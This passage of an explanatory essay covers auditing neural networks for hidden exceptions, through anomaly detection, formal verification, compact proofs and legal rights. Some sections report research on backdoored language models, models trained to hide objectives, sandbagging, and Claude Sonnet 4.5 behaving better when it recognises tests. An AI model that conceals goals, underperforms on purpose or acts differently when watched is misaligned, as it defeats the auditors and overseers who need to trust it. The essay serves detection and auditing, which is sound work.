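The first new applicant's score rises and falls with the trusted applicant's, so their correlation is 1. The second new applicant's score depends on the weight on h3, which doesn't affect the trusted applicant's score, so the correlation is 0. The network approved all three, but the correlations show that it approved the second new applicant by a different process.

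An ordinary refused applicant would not correlate with (5, 2, 3) either, because the refusal depends on h2. One version of the method therefore averages the correlations within each class of trusted cases, such as approvals and refusals, and keeps the highest average, so a normal case only has to resemble one class.

Keenan and colleagues also explain why a hidden mechanism should show up this way. If it shared all its important weights with normal decisions, it would probably disturb those decisions and someone would notice. A well-hidden mechanism therefore tends to depend on combinations of weights that can change without affecting normal cases. Keenan and colleagues confirmed this in a small network that reads handwritten digits, but they caution that larger networks may differ.

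### How well it worked

To test a detector, researchers need to know which cases are exceptional. They usually train a network with a *backdoor*, which makes it respond abnormally whenever the input contains a particular trigger. Keenan and colleagues used image classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor, trained on four datasets. They scored each defence by

(fall in the backdoor's success rate − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

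A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5% and lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points scores (0.95 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.955. A normal image that the detector flags counts as an error.

When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, the best version of the new method scored 0.93 on average, compared with 0.83 for the next best defence. When 0.1% did, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59, not far above the score with no defence. A backdoor learned from so few examples may seldom work, and stopping one that seldom works raises the score little. The low scores therefore don't necessarily mean that the detector missed most of the triggered images.

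These results somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work in an audit. The researchers knew which images had triggers and used this to choose the threshold that gave each detector its best score. An auditor would have to set the threshold without knowing which images had triggers.

A second version, which compares new cases with one another as well as with the trusted set, scored 0.97. It suits an auditor reviewing a whole year's log at once. But it probably works better when exceptional cases form a cluster, and nearly half of the test images contained a trigger. Five exceptions among 50,000 applications may not form a cluster.

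The experiment most like a lending audit used Gemma 2-2B, a small language model from Google. Each prompt contained a short biography and a request. The researchers trained the model to reply with an insult if the biography was that of a software engineer, and to answer normally otherwise. The trigger was a fact about a person that the model had to infer from the text, much as a hidden exception in lending might depend on an applicant's occupation. The new method separated the two kinds of case with an AUC of 0.98, while four detectors based on activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76.

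The method is slow. It took about 12 seconds per case on Gemma 2-2B, where the other detectors took a tenth of a second, and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. At the slower rate, checking 50,000 loan decisions would take one processor about 15 days. That is practical for a yearly audit, and Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and checking only the cases it flags.

### Detectors that work on some tasks and fail on others

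A backdoor that produces insults is very different from normal behaviour. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* provides a subtler test. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". For example, the faulty rule for addition accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so 12 + 14 = 36 counts as true. The models answer "True" or "False" under both names, so the form of the answer doesn't reveal which rule they used. A detector built only from easy questions under Alice's name distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95.

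Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that such detectors might just be recognising the name. Their study, led by the research group EleutherAI, used 16 names for each character. The trusted set had easy questions under four of the Alice-like names, and the test set had hard questions under other names. This usually made detection harder, sometimes much harder.

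The researchers tried many detectors on two language models. The table shows the average AUC across detectors for three of the tasks, with the best detector's result in brackets.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Detection usually worked well for arithmetic, but on other subjects it was often close to chance, especially with Llama. On some tasks, Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for the two characters, so there was little to detect. That doesn't explain the population and sentiment results, because Llama had learned the difference on those tasks.

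Using several detectors may not help much. Most detectors based on activations made nearly the same distinctions, and the results of some pairs had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99. Detectors that estimated the effect of changing activations were more independent, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

Keenan and colleagues also tested their method on a quirky model and got an AUC of 1. But the task was addition, on which the older detectors also did very well, and the new questions were no harder than the trusted ones. The result therefore doesn't show whether the method would work on the subjects where the older detectors failed.

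An auditor therefore needs to test the detector on the kind of decision the lender makes. The auditor could, for example, train a copy of the lender's model to follow a different rule for a known group of applicants, then check whether the detector flags them. If it does, the detector can find that exception in that copy, but it might still miss a subtler one.

### False alarms and the trusted set

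Even a good detector will flag mostly normal cases when exceptions are rare. Keenan and colleagues mention setting the threshold to flag 5% of the trusted set. In a set of 50,000 applications, five of which have code 10, that threshold would produce about 2,500 false alarms. If the detector caught all five exceptions, only about one alarm in 500 would be real. That is still far better than random sampling, since 2,500 files chosen at random would include at least one code 10 applicant less than a quarter of the time.

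A stricter threshold that flagged one normal case in 1,000 would produce about 50 false alarms, but choosing it requires many trusted cases. With 300, the auditor cannot reliably tell where the most unusual 0.1% begins.

Many false alarms will come from legitimate applicants who are unusual, such as someone with no credit history or a much higher income than anyone in the trusted set. In one experiment by Keenan and colleagues, photographs of house numbers clustered separately from photographs of the animals and vehicles the network had learned to classify. Their method detected the difference even though nobody had planted an exception for house numbers.

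Difficult cases can cause the same problem. Mallen and colleagues warn that it may be hard to choose a threshold when the trusted set contains only easy cases and the detector also has to accept hard ones. If a lender's trusted set contains only clear approvals and refusals, the detector may flag borderline applicants just because they are borderline.

The balance of outcomes may also matter. In a set of science questions that Johnston and colleagues used, the right answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. Detectors for Mistral averaged an AUC of only 0.52 on these questions, and the researchers think the shift in right answers between easy and hard questions may have contributed. The trusted set should therefore include approvals, refusals and close calls from every type of applicant the lender serves.

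Someone also has to judge whether the trusted cases are normal. Checking that the decisions are correct isn't enough, because the network may have reached some of them by the exceptional mechanism. In the lending network, approving an applicant with code 10 and a high income is reasonable, but if the trusted set included many such applicants, the detector would learn to treat a positive h3 as normal.

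A rare exception is unlikely to contaminate a trusted set much if the auditor chooses the set at random, but a set that the lender picks itself doesn't have this protection. If the auditor chooses 2,500 past decisions at random and one application in 10,000 has code 10, the set has about a 78% chance of containing no such application. Keenan and colleagues tested much heavier contamination on one image classifier. When 1% of the trusted images contained the same trigger, the AUC of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.988, and at 5% it fell to 0.878. An exception common enough to do serious damage would be easy to find by ordinary sampling.

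When the detector flags a case, the auditor can use swaps to find out why. Copying h3 from the applicant (2, 5, 10) into the forward pass for (2, 5, 3) turns a refusal into an approval without changing income or debt, which confirms that h3 can decide the outcome by itself. If the detector had flagged an applicant only because their income was very high, h3 would be zero and the subtraction rule would still predict the decision, so the auditor could dismiss the alarm.

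## Proving a claim for every input

Sampling and anomaly detection cover only the inputs that someone runs through the network, which for a language model are a negligible share of the possible ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible prompts of 100 tokens. A computer testing a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^27 of them.

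A proof can cover a whole region of inputs without running each one. It establishes limits that the network's output can't cross anywhere in the region. Computer scientists call this *neural network verification*.

### Intervals in the lending network

The simplest method replaces each input with an interval, the range of values it may take, and works out the range of each unit in turn. Take every applicant to the three-unit lending network with an income from 2 to 4, a debt from 6 to 8 and a code from 0 to 9:

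- x − y lies between 2 − 8 = −6 and 4 − 6 = −2, so h1 is 0.
- y − x lies between 2 and 6, and so does h2.
- z − 9 is never above 0, so h3 is 0.
- The score, h1 − 2·h2 + 10·h3, lies between −12 and −4.

The cut-off is 1, so the network refuses everybody in this region, including an applicant with an income of 3.017 whom nobody has tested.

If we extend the region to include code 10, h3 can be anything from 0 to 1, and the upper limit on the score rises from −4 to 6, so we can no longer prove that the network refuses everyone. An auditor who looks for the reason will find that the applicant (4, 6, 10) scores 6 and gets the loan. The proof fails however rare code 10 is in the lender's files, and the auditor doesn't need to suspect the branch code beforehand.

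A failed proof doesn't always mean that an exception exists, because the intervals may be too wide. Suppose we want to prove that the score never exceeds income minus debt at codes 0 to 9. For incomes from 4 to 6 and debts from 3 to 5, the score lies between −2 and 3, and income minus debt lies between −1 and 3. From these ranges alone, the score could exceed income minus debt by as much as 4. But a gap that large would require combining one applicant's score with another applicant's income and debt.

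Splitting the region solves the problem. Where income is at least as high as debt, h2 is 0 and the score equals income minus debt. Where debt is higher, h1 is 0 and the score equals twice that difference, which is lower than the difference itself because the difference is negative. Each half has a single pattern of active units, so the network is a weighted sum there. Modern verifiers combine this kind of splitting with tighter bounds.

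### Circuits that hold over a region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to check circuits. Their test needs some example inputs, a distance ε and a tolerance δ. A circuit passes if

|circuit's output − full network's output| ≤ δ

for every input within ε of an example, while all the components outside the circuit stay at fixed values, such as zero. For an image, "within ε" means that no pixel value changes by more than ε.

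To prove this, they join two copies of the network into one larger network. The first copy is the full network, and the second has everything outside the circuit fixed. Both receive the same input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. Without the shared input, the verifier would be comparing the two copies on different images, which was the problem with our intervals.

Their search removes components one at a time, and only when the verifier can still prove the bound. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search but checked the bound only on the examples themselves, three images per circuit. They then used the verifier to check whether the bound held over the whole region for these sampling-based circuits.

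| Task | Sampling-based circuits that held over the region | Average parts kept (sampling) | Average parts kept (proof) | Average time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

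All of the proved circuits held, as their proofs guarantee, and they needed only a few more parts than the sampling-based ones. Most of the sampling-based circuits failed, even though the regions were so small that, for traffic signs, a person could hardly see the difference between an original image and an altered one.

The failure rate depends on what the circuit has to match. The figures in the table use a limit on how far one output score may differ. When Hadad and colleagues required only that the network's chosen digit keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampling-based digit circuits met the requirement. An auditor who cares more about decisions than scores could reasonably use a standard like that.

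Larger regions are much harder. When the researchers raised ε for the digits from 0.01 to 0.05, none of the sampling-based circuits held. The proved circuits grew to an average of 29 of the network's 34 neurons, so they explain very little about it.

Removing components one at a time can also leave a circuit with parts it doesn't need. In the researchers' example, a network should output x2, and one circuit for it combines x2 with two copies of x1 by "exclusive or", so the copies cancel. Removing either copy alone gives wrong answers, so the search keeps both, even though removing both would leave the output correct. An auditor comparing two circuits might mistake such a pair for a second mechanism. The researchers prove that the search avoids keeping such unneeded parts if the circuit must also work when the components outside it vary over a wide enough range, under a technical condition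 on that range.

These proofs are still far from showing that a network decides every case by the same mechanism. Each one covers near-copies of three images, and each set of three has its own circuit. The definition allows more varied examples, so an auditor could ask for one circuit that holds for near-copies of applicants from every branch. But that circuit might still combine two mechanisms, like the circuit that Rai and colleagues found for addition and entity binding.

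### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation of the mechanism can make a proof much shorter. Without understanding the lending network's units, someone would have to test applicants one by one to prove that it follows the subtraction rule at codes 0 to 9. Understanding them reduces the proof to two steps, showing that h3 is zero at those codes and that h1 and h2 apply the rule. If one application in 10,000 has code 10, the network must follow the rule on at least 99.99% of applications.

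Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models. Each takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest, a task the researchers call Max-of-K (here K = 4). The networks are right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

The researchers found that the networks attend much more to larger numbers and copy the numbers they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. Given 5, 10, 20 and 21, a typical network would give about 77% of its attention to 21 and nearly all the rest to 20.

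Each proof has two parts. One is a calculation that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number can't be higher than the network's true accuracy. The argument is short, so the researchers measure a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the calculation.

| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
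|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2^47, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 2^25, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | 2^21, about 2 million | 70.2% |

Because attention produces a weighted average, the second method can cover the input 7, 12, 40, 30 by checking simpler inputs such as 7, 7, 40, 30 and 12, 12, 40, 30. If the network answers all the related simple inputs correctly, it must also answer the mixed one correctly. The third method uses the finding that small numbers get little attention. It assumes that every number far enough below the maximum does as much harm as the worst of them could, so it doesn't need to check each one separately.

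Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs tended to use more of the explanation, so the researchers had fewer unexplained quantities to measure. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. The evidence for this second pattern is moderate. In the group of proofs where it was clearest, closeness of fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

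A short proof can also guarantee almost nothing. Some of the strategies gave a lower limit on accuracy of about 0.0003% for networks that were almost always right.

A guarantee of 95.31% leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs uncovered, and a hidden exception could be among them. The method counts the network as wrong on every input where it can't prove the network right, so for this task an auditor could list the uncovered inputs and run them all. The same approach can bound measures other than accuracy, and the most useful one for an audit would be the share of cases in which the network follows the announced rule.

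Compact proofs can also help researchers choose between rival explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two research teams that studied the same model on the same task and proposed incompatible mechanisms. The task was to combine two elements of a mathematical group, as in addition modulo 113, a simple example. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proposes a third explanation and turns all three into proofs. The new explanation gave shorter proofs with stronger guarantees, which is a better reason to prefer it than its plausibility.

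### Small errors that add up

No explanation accounts for every number in a trained network. A proof must allow for the largest error the omitted parts could cause, and over several steps these worst-case errors multiply together.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with one layer. The strength of the network's attention depends on a product of four tables of weights. Replacing the whole product with a simple approximation caused a small error. But when they approximated each table separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their upper limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing.

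The problem is worse with more layers. Suppose each layer of a network can triple any error it receives and add up to 0.1 of its own. The error is then at most 0.1 after one layer, 3 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4 after two, 1.3 after three, and about 26,600 after twelve, the number of layers in GPT-2 small. The real errors may largely cancel, but a proof can't rely on this unless someone can explain why they do. Gross and colleagues doubt that a short explanation always exists, and suggest that researchers might have to settle for arguments about what typically happens.

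The other obstacle is that somebody has to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a procedure that starts from a *crosscoder* and would apply to any model that has one. A crosscoder is a separate network trained to describe the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. When the researchers tried the procedure on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, they got a useful guarantee for some individual layers, but the errors were too large for one about the whole model.

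Much of the error arises when several features act on the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for this overlap. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full description's performance with the penalty and 10% without it. This is progress because proofs about single features are easier to write, but too strong a penalty makes the description as a whole less accurate.

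### Certifying the search for a circuit

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) instead proves that a circuit would stay the same if the researcher had used slightly different examples to find it. This addresses a problem from earlier in the audit, when repeated searches on similar data returned different edges.

Their method works with any circuit search:

1. Make 1,000 smaller copies of the dataset, deleting each example at random with a set probability, such as 60%.
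2. Search for a circuit in each copy, and count how often each component appears.
3. Keep a component if it appears often enough, for example with a probability above 95%. Certify it as outside the circuit if it is absent that often.
4. Leave out all the other components as undecided.

With confidence of 99.9%, the components it certifies keep their status after any r changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example. The value of r is

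log(1.5 − τ) / log(p)

rounded down, where τ is the required probability and p the chance of deletion. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change. Covering five changes with the same τ would require deleting about 89% of the examples each time, which leaves little to search unless the dataset is large. With larger datasets, the researchers reached guarantees of up to 59 changes.

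The tests used 100 classes of photograph from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and a classifier called ResNet-101. The certified circuits kept 33.6% of the components and recognised 95% of the images, compared with 70% and 83% for ordinary circuits. In GPT-2 Small, both kinds of circuit solved the indirect object task, a harder version of it and the greater-than task with 100% accuracy on the usual prompts, but the certified circuits used 58%, 38% and 75% fewer edges, respectively.

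The ImageNet result is less reassuring for an audit than it looks, because the full network recognised only 78% of the images. The researchers built and tested each circuit on images of a single class, so leaving out components that favour other classes can raise its accuracy. A circuit that is right on 95% of the images must give a different answer from the network on at least 17% of them. On a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong, the certified circuits scored 94% and the network 7%. Those circuits may describe how the network recognises a crocodile correctly, but they can't explain its mistakes.

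A stable circuit can also leave out a hidden exception. Suppose an auditor searches the lending network using 500 applications, one of which has code 10, and the search includes h3 whenever that application is in the sample. If each application has a 60% chance of being deleted from the sample, h3 will appear in about 40% of the circuits. That is too often for the method to certify that h3 is outside the circuit, but not often enough to keep it, so the method leaves it out as undecided. The auditor should therefore ask for the list of undecided components, which may be more useful than the certified circuit.

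### How far proofs reach

Exact verification of a ReLU network is slow because it may require considering every possible pattern of active units, and each additional unit can double the number of patterns. The problem is *NP-hard*, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists. Many practical cases are easier than the worst case. When Hadad and colleagues checked their sampling-based circuits, with a limit of 45 seconds on the splitting, only 1% to 5% of the checks ended without an answer. Faster methods use looser bounds and may fail to prove true claims.

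Their networks were also very small. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, and of the four networks, the one with the most components has 72 filters, each of which detects one small pattern across an image. Language models in everyday use have billions of parameters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call getting useful compact proofs for much larger models an open problem.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) is the most recent attempt on language models. It examines simpler stand-in networks, which researchers train to reproduce the values at one layer from a short list of labelled features. They then use the active features to explain the model. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far such stand-ins could differ from GPT-2 when synonyms replace the words in a sentence. They had to treat each layer separately because verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs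 through the whole model.

The stand-ins became less accurate in later layers, and Ladner and Althoff think the errors there may be too large for meaningful interpretation. They also found specific inputs that produced large differences, so loose bounds don't explain the inaccuracy. Retraining one stand-in with the help of a verifier cut the proven limit on its error by about 90%. Even then, they could prove that only two or three of its 20 strongest features would survive a change of synonyms. Part of the instability probably comes from the model itself, whose next-word prediction changed in 21% of cases when one word was replaced by a synonym.

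A lender's small scoring network would be much easier to verify. The credit-risk network that Scaramuzza and colleagues used, for example, had fewer parameters than the digit network. A verifier could plausibly check such a network over realistic ranges of income and debt, although wide ranges take longer and nobody in these studies tested a lending model.

A lender could also hide exceptions deliberately. Theorists have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can plant some exceptions that no efficient method will find.

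## What an audit report can claim

If somebody can plant an exception that no efficient method will find, an auditor can't honestly certify that a large network has none. The auditor can still make narrower claims. The table lists four, with the evidence and access each requires.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Access needed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same program made every decision | A model and settings sealed in advance, a complete log, and matching re-runs or a zero-knowledge proof for each case | The weights and the log, or the commitment and the proofs | Whether the log is complete, and how the program decides |
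| Tested pairs received the same treatment | Pairs of cases that differ in one stated respect, and repeats to measure run-to-run variation | Permission to submit cases with the organisation's own prompt and settings | Untested cases, other differences between cases, and the mechanism |
| One mechanism decides the cases in a tested range | A stated algorithm, swaps and transfer tests between groups, and a check that the tests can detect two rules | The weights, the activations and real cases | Rare exceptions, cases outside the range, and finer levels of description |
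| One mechanism decides every possible input | A proof that the network carries out the stated steps over the whole input range | The weights of a network small enough to verify | Whether the organisation used this network, and whether the rule is a good one |

Establishing one claim in the table doesn't establish the claims above it. A lender could prove that a small network follows one rule on every input and then use a different network to decide its customers' applications.

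A report can claim that a network decides every case by the same process only if the proof covers the network's internal steps as well as its decisions. A network whose decisions always match a rule may still use different internal steps in different cases. Neel Nanda's group comes close to such a proof with its account of how a network does modular addition, which the group could check on every input. Nobody has done anything similar for a language model in everyday use.

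### A finding for an invented lender

Suppose that Calder Finance, an invented lender, decided 50,000 applications last year with a network of several million parameters. It gives an auditor the weights, the log and a working copy of the system. An honest finding might read:

> Calder sealed its model before it received the first application. We re-ran all 50,000 logged applications on the sealed model and got the same decision every time. We have not established that the log contains every application Calder received. We also re-ran 3,000 randomly chosen applications after changing only the branch number, to another branch picked at random, and no decision changed. At 95% confidence, such a change would alter at most 0.1% of decisions, or about 50 in the year. We did not test other changes. For the 46,000 applicants with at least two years of credit history, the evidence supports one mechanism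 at the level of whole components. The network estimates the income left after debt payments and compares it with a threshold. This rule predicted 45,310 of the decisions (98.5%). Of the other 690, 655 were close to the cut-off. We could not explain the remaining 35, and we list them in an annex. In 2,000 trials where copying the estimate from one applicant to another should have changed the decision, it did so 1,940 times (97%). For the 4,000 applicants with shorter credit histories, the network uses a different mechanism, based mainly on time in their current job. Each group's circuit and rule failed on the other group. Our results would probably not show an exception that did not arise in last year's applications, and somebody could have hidden one deliberately. We did not assess whether either rule is fair or lawful.

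Calder could truthfully advertise that it put every logged application through the same program, but "We use the same process for every applicant" would mislead the 4,000 people whose applications the network decided by another mechanism. The annex also matters, because a 98.5% success rate does not help the 35 applicants whose decisions the auditor couldn't explain, and their files are the best place to look for another exception.

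### What interpretability has added to audits so far

Auditors have not yet published a finding like Calder's about a working lender's model. Most audits that use interpretability have looked for a hidden problem that somebody put there. That is easier, because one good lead can reveal a problem, while a single exception disproves the claim that a model decides every case by the same mechanism.

The best-known example is a blind audit that Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. They trained a language model to exploit invented flaws in *reward models*, the models that score a language model's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The model also learned not to reveal its objective when asked. Four teams then investigated it without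 knowing the objective. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

The successful teams questioned the model, searched its training data, and used *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations into many features that people can try to label. The training data included documents about the supposed flaws, so the experiment is better evidence for the value of access than of interpretability alone. A lender's files are unlikely to describe its hidden exception.

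*AuditBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, compares auditing tools on 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that needed no access to the model's internals, such as other language models that wrote varied prompts. Some tools that worked well by themselves didn't improve the agent's results. How hard a behaviour was to find also depended on how the researchers had implanted it, so an auditor can't assume that a success rate on the benchmark applies to a real model.

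The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder exercise in 2025. One team trained models, some of which deliberately performed badly under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models, which is close to looking for a hidden exception. The second team couldn't do this reliably. Methods that examined activations looked more promising than questioning the models, but they weren't reliable either.

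Anthropic also used interpretability to assess a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before releasing it in 2025. It looked for internal features related to recognising a test and suppressed them, and the model then behaved worse in some of the tests. This suggests that part of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test, which questioning alone could not have established. The result is evidence about whether the model acts the same way in tests and in real use, but it doesn't show that one mechanism produces all its answers.

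### What an organisation gains from a verified process

If Calder used the same program all year, a test the auditor runs in December also applies to a loan refused in March. Evidence that the network decides every application by the same process also applies to applications nobody has tested. An auditor who has only the outcomes can estimate how many other applicants an error affects, but not which ones. If the auditor knows that the error is in the estimate of income left after debt payments, they can work out which applicants have a wrong estimate.

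An organisation that has kept the program and the inputs can also re-run a past decision with one fact changed. Re-running the refused application (2, 5, 3) shows that the three-unit lending network would have approved it with an income of 6 or a debt of 1. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that an appropriate explanation could tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is reliable only if the re-run uses the program that made the original decision.

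In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes giving people a right to run such tests themselves, without seeing the model's internals. He argues that an applicant who is told "insufficient credit history" may understand the refusal but cannot check it. He also examined 168 legal cases about automated decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. Challengers won or secured a substantial settlement in 101 of the 109 cases where they obtained at least some evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they obtained none.

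These figures don't show that access caused the success. Stewart warns that the cases are a selected group, and he classified all of them himself. He counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people with strong cases may find that easier to do. Another 17 cases without access were still in progress.

A correction to a shared process can apply to every case at once. Changing the weight on h3 in the lending network from 10 to 0 removes the exception at code 10 and leaves all other decisions unchanged. The lender can then re-run its log with the old and new weights and list every applicant whose result changes. In a larger network, a correction may have side effects, which the same comparison would reveal for past cases. A correction may also miss some people. If Calder corrects the way its network estimates income after debt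 payments, the 4,000 applicants with short credit histories may not benefit, because the network decides their applications by another mechanism.

### How consistent human decision-makers are

A lender that didn't use a network would have to use people, and people also treat similar cases differently. In 1974, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge of the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, reported a study in which 50 federal judges read the same 20 case files and proposed a sentence for each. In one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison and no fine to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison.

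Everyone read the same files, so differences between the cases can't explain the range. But nobody went to prison as a result, and judges may decide differently when they have heard the lawyers and the defendant is in front of them.

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied more than 22,000 real bail cases decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In each case, the magistrate either released the defendant on a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance, or set a bond secured by money. The researchers described each magistrate's decisions with small decision trees, which classify a case using at most five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is 24 or younger.

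The researchers set aside about 18% of the cases because they didn't fit any of the good trees for the magistrate who decided them. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, one small tree then matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions. For a magistrate with an average share of excluded cases, matching 85% of the rest means matching about 70% of all decisions (0.82 × 0.85).

The magistrates' trees were often very different. Those for Judges 4 and 9 gave opposite predictions for 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger. In pairs of similar cases, the same magistrate decided both cases the same way about 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so about 55% of the time.

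Manchanda and colleagues describe 55% as close to random guessing, but that comparison is doubtful. Magistrates denied a personal bond in 82.5% of cases in the full dataset, so two cases chosen at random would have the same outcome about 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). A baseline of 50% makes sense only if the sample contained the two outcomes about equally often. The gap between 76% and 55% is better evidence, because both figures start from the same cases. That gap may still be too large, because setting aside the decisions that didn't fit a magistrate's usual pattern probably made each magistrate look more consistent.

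Some cases that look alike in the data also differed in ways the magistrates knew about. The researchers read the records for 100 of the excluded cases and traced all 100 to errors on forms, charges in other counties, or details missing from the data. The magistrates' caseloads also differed somewhat. A program that predicted the magistrate from the facts of a case was right 12.7% of the time, compared with 4.8% by chance.

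These rates are not comparable with the results for language models, because Priest's reworded complaints described the same events, while two bail cases are only similar. A fair comparison would give people and the network the same files, as Partridge and Eldridge did with their judges.

A network's clearest advantage over a human judge is that an auditor can examine it more thoroughly. For Judge 1, the researchers found 1,188 different trees that described the decisions about equally well. They could not tell which one, if any, resembled the magistrate's reasoning, and nobody can return a magistrate to an earlier state of mind and repeat a hearing with one fact changed. An auditor with several explanations of a network can test them by swapping activations or constructing a case on which they disagree.

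### What consistency does not provide

A process can be the same for everyone and still be wrong or unjust, like the rule that took a point off for a particular surname. Consistency makes such an injustice easier to prove, because a test on one applicant is evidence about everyone else with that surname. But correcting it still requires somebody to run the test and have the power to change the rule. A certificate of consistency could make a correction less likely if people read it as a certificate of fairness.

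Another objection is that uniform rules can fail unusual people. Lawyers distinguish *rules*, which fix the result in advance, from *standards*, which leave room for judgment. Manchanda and colleagues give the example of two defendants charged with the same class of family assault. A magistrate released only one of them on a personal bond, because the other's assault was more severe. The court's data didn't record severity, so a program that used only those data would have treated the two defendants alike.

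An organisation can add the missing fact to the program's inputs, but it can't foresee every relevant fact. It can also let a person override the program. Manchanda and colleagues think people will always be needed to handle unusual circumstances and errors in the data. Overrides bring back some of the variation between people, so the organisation should log each one with its reason, and an auditor should test them separately. If Calder's staff changed 2,000 of the network's 50,000 decisions, a finding about the network would not describe how Calder decided those 2,000 applications.

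A shared model can also repeat the same mistake across every firm that uses it. Suppose that three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of people who would repay. If their mistakes are independent, all three refuse only 0.1% of such people (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they use the same model with the same data and cut-off, all three refuse 10%. The average lender is no less accurate, but a person wrongly refused by one lender is now refused by the others too. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that firms can make worse choices overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even though it is more accurate than any one firm's own method.

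Correcting the shared model helps the customers of all three lenders, but an applicant refused everywhere may need the loan before anyone finds the mistake. Independent human judgment gives applicants second chances partly because people are inconsistent. Lenders could preserve some of these second chances by using different models or having a person review refusals, and each lender could still apply its own process consistently.

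### What the law requires

The laws considered here mainly give a person rights to information about their own case. They don't require a lender to prove that one mechanism decides every case, or to commit to its model in advance, as procedural regularity would.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's full judgment about the refused phone contract, interprets the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and shows why the words "actually applied" matter. Dun & Bradstreet had given the customer a score that showed very good credit standing, and had said it gave certain data about her equal weight. But the phone company had turned her down because of the assessment it received. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the result it actually used, including why this differed from the score it had disclosed. Even a detailed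 description of every step would not be a clear enough explanation.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the customer to receive the formula, the values assigned to her, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after hers. With the data behind those scores, the customer could have checked whether the rule she was told about also produced other people's results. The Court of Justice of the European Union didn't give her an automatic right to those scores and data. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

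The ruling covers the same-program claim for one decision, because the explanation has to describe the procedure the company used. It also covers mechanism, but only through a simplified account of that one result. It doesn't require the company to show that it treated other customers the same way, although a regulator with the confidential material might be able to check this.

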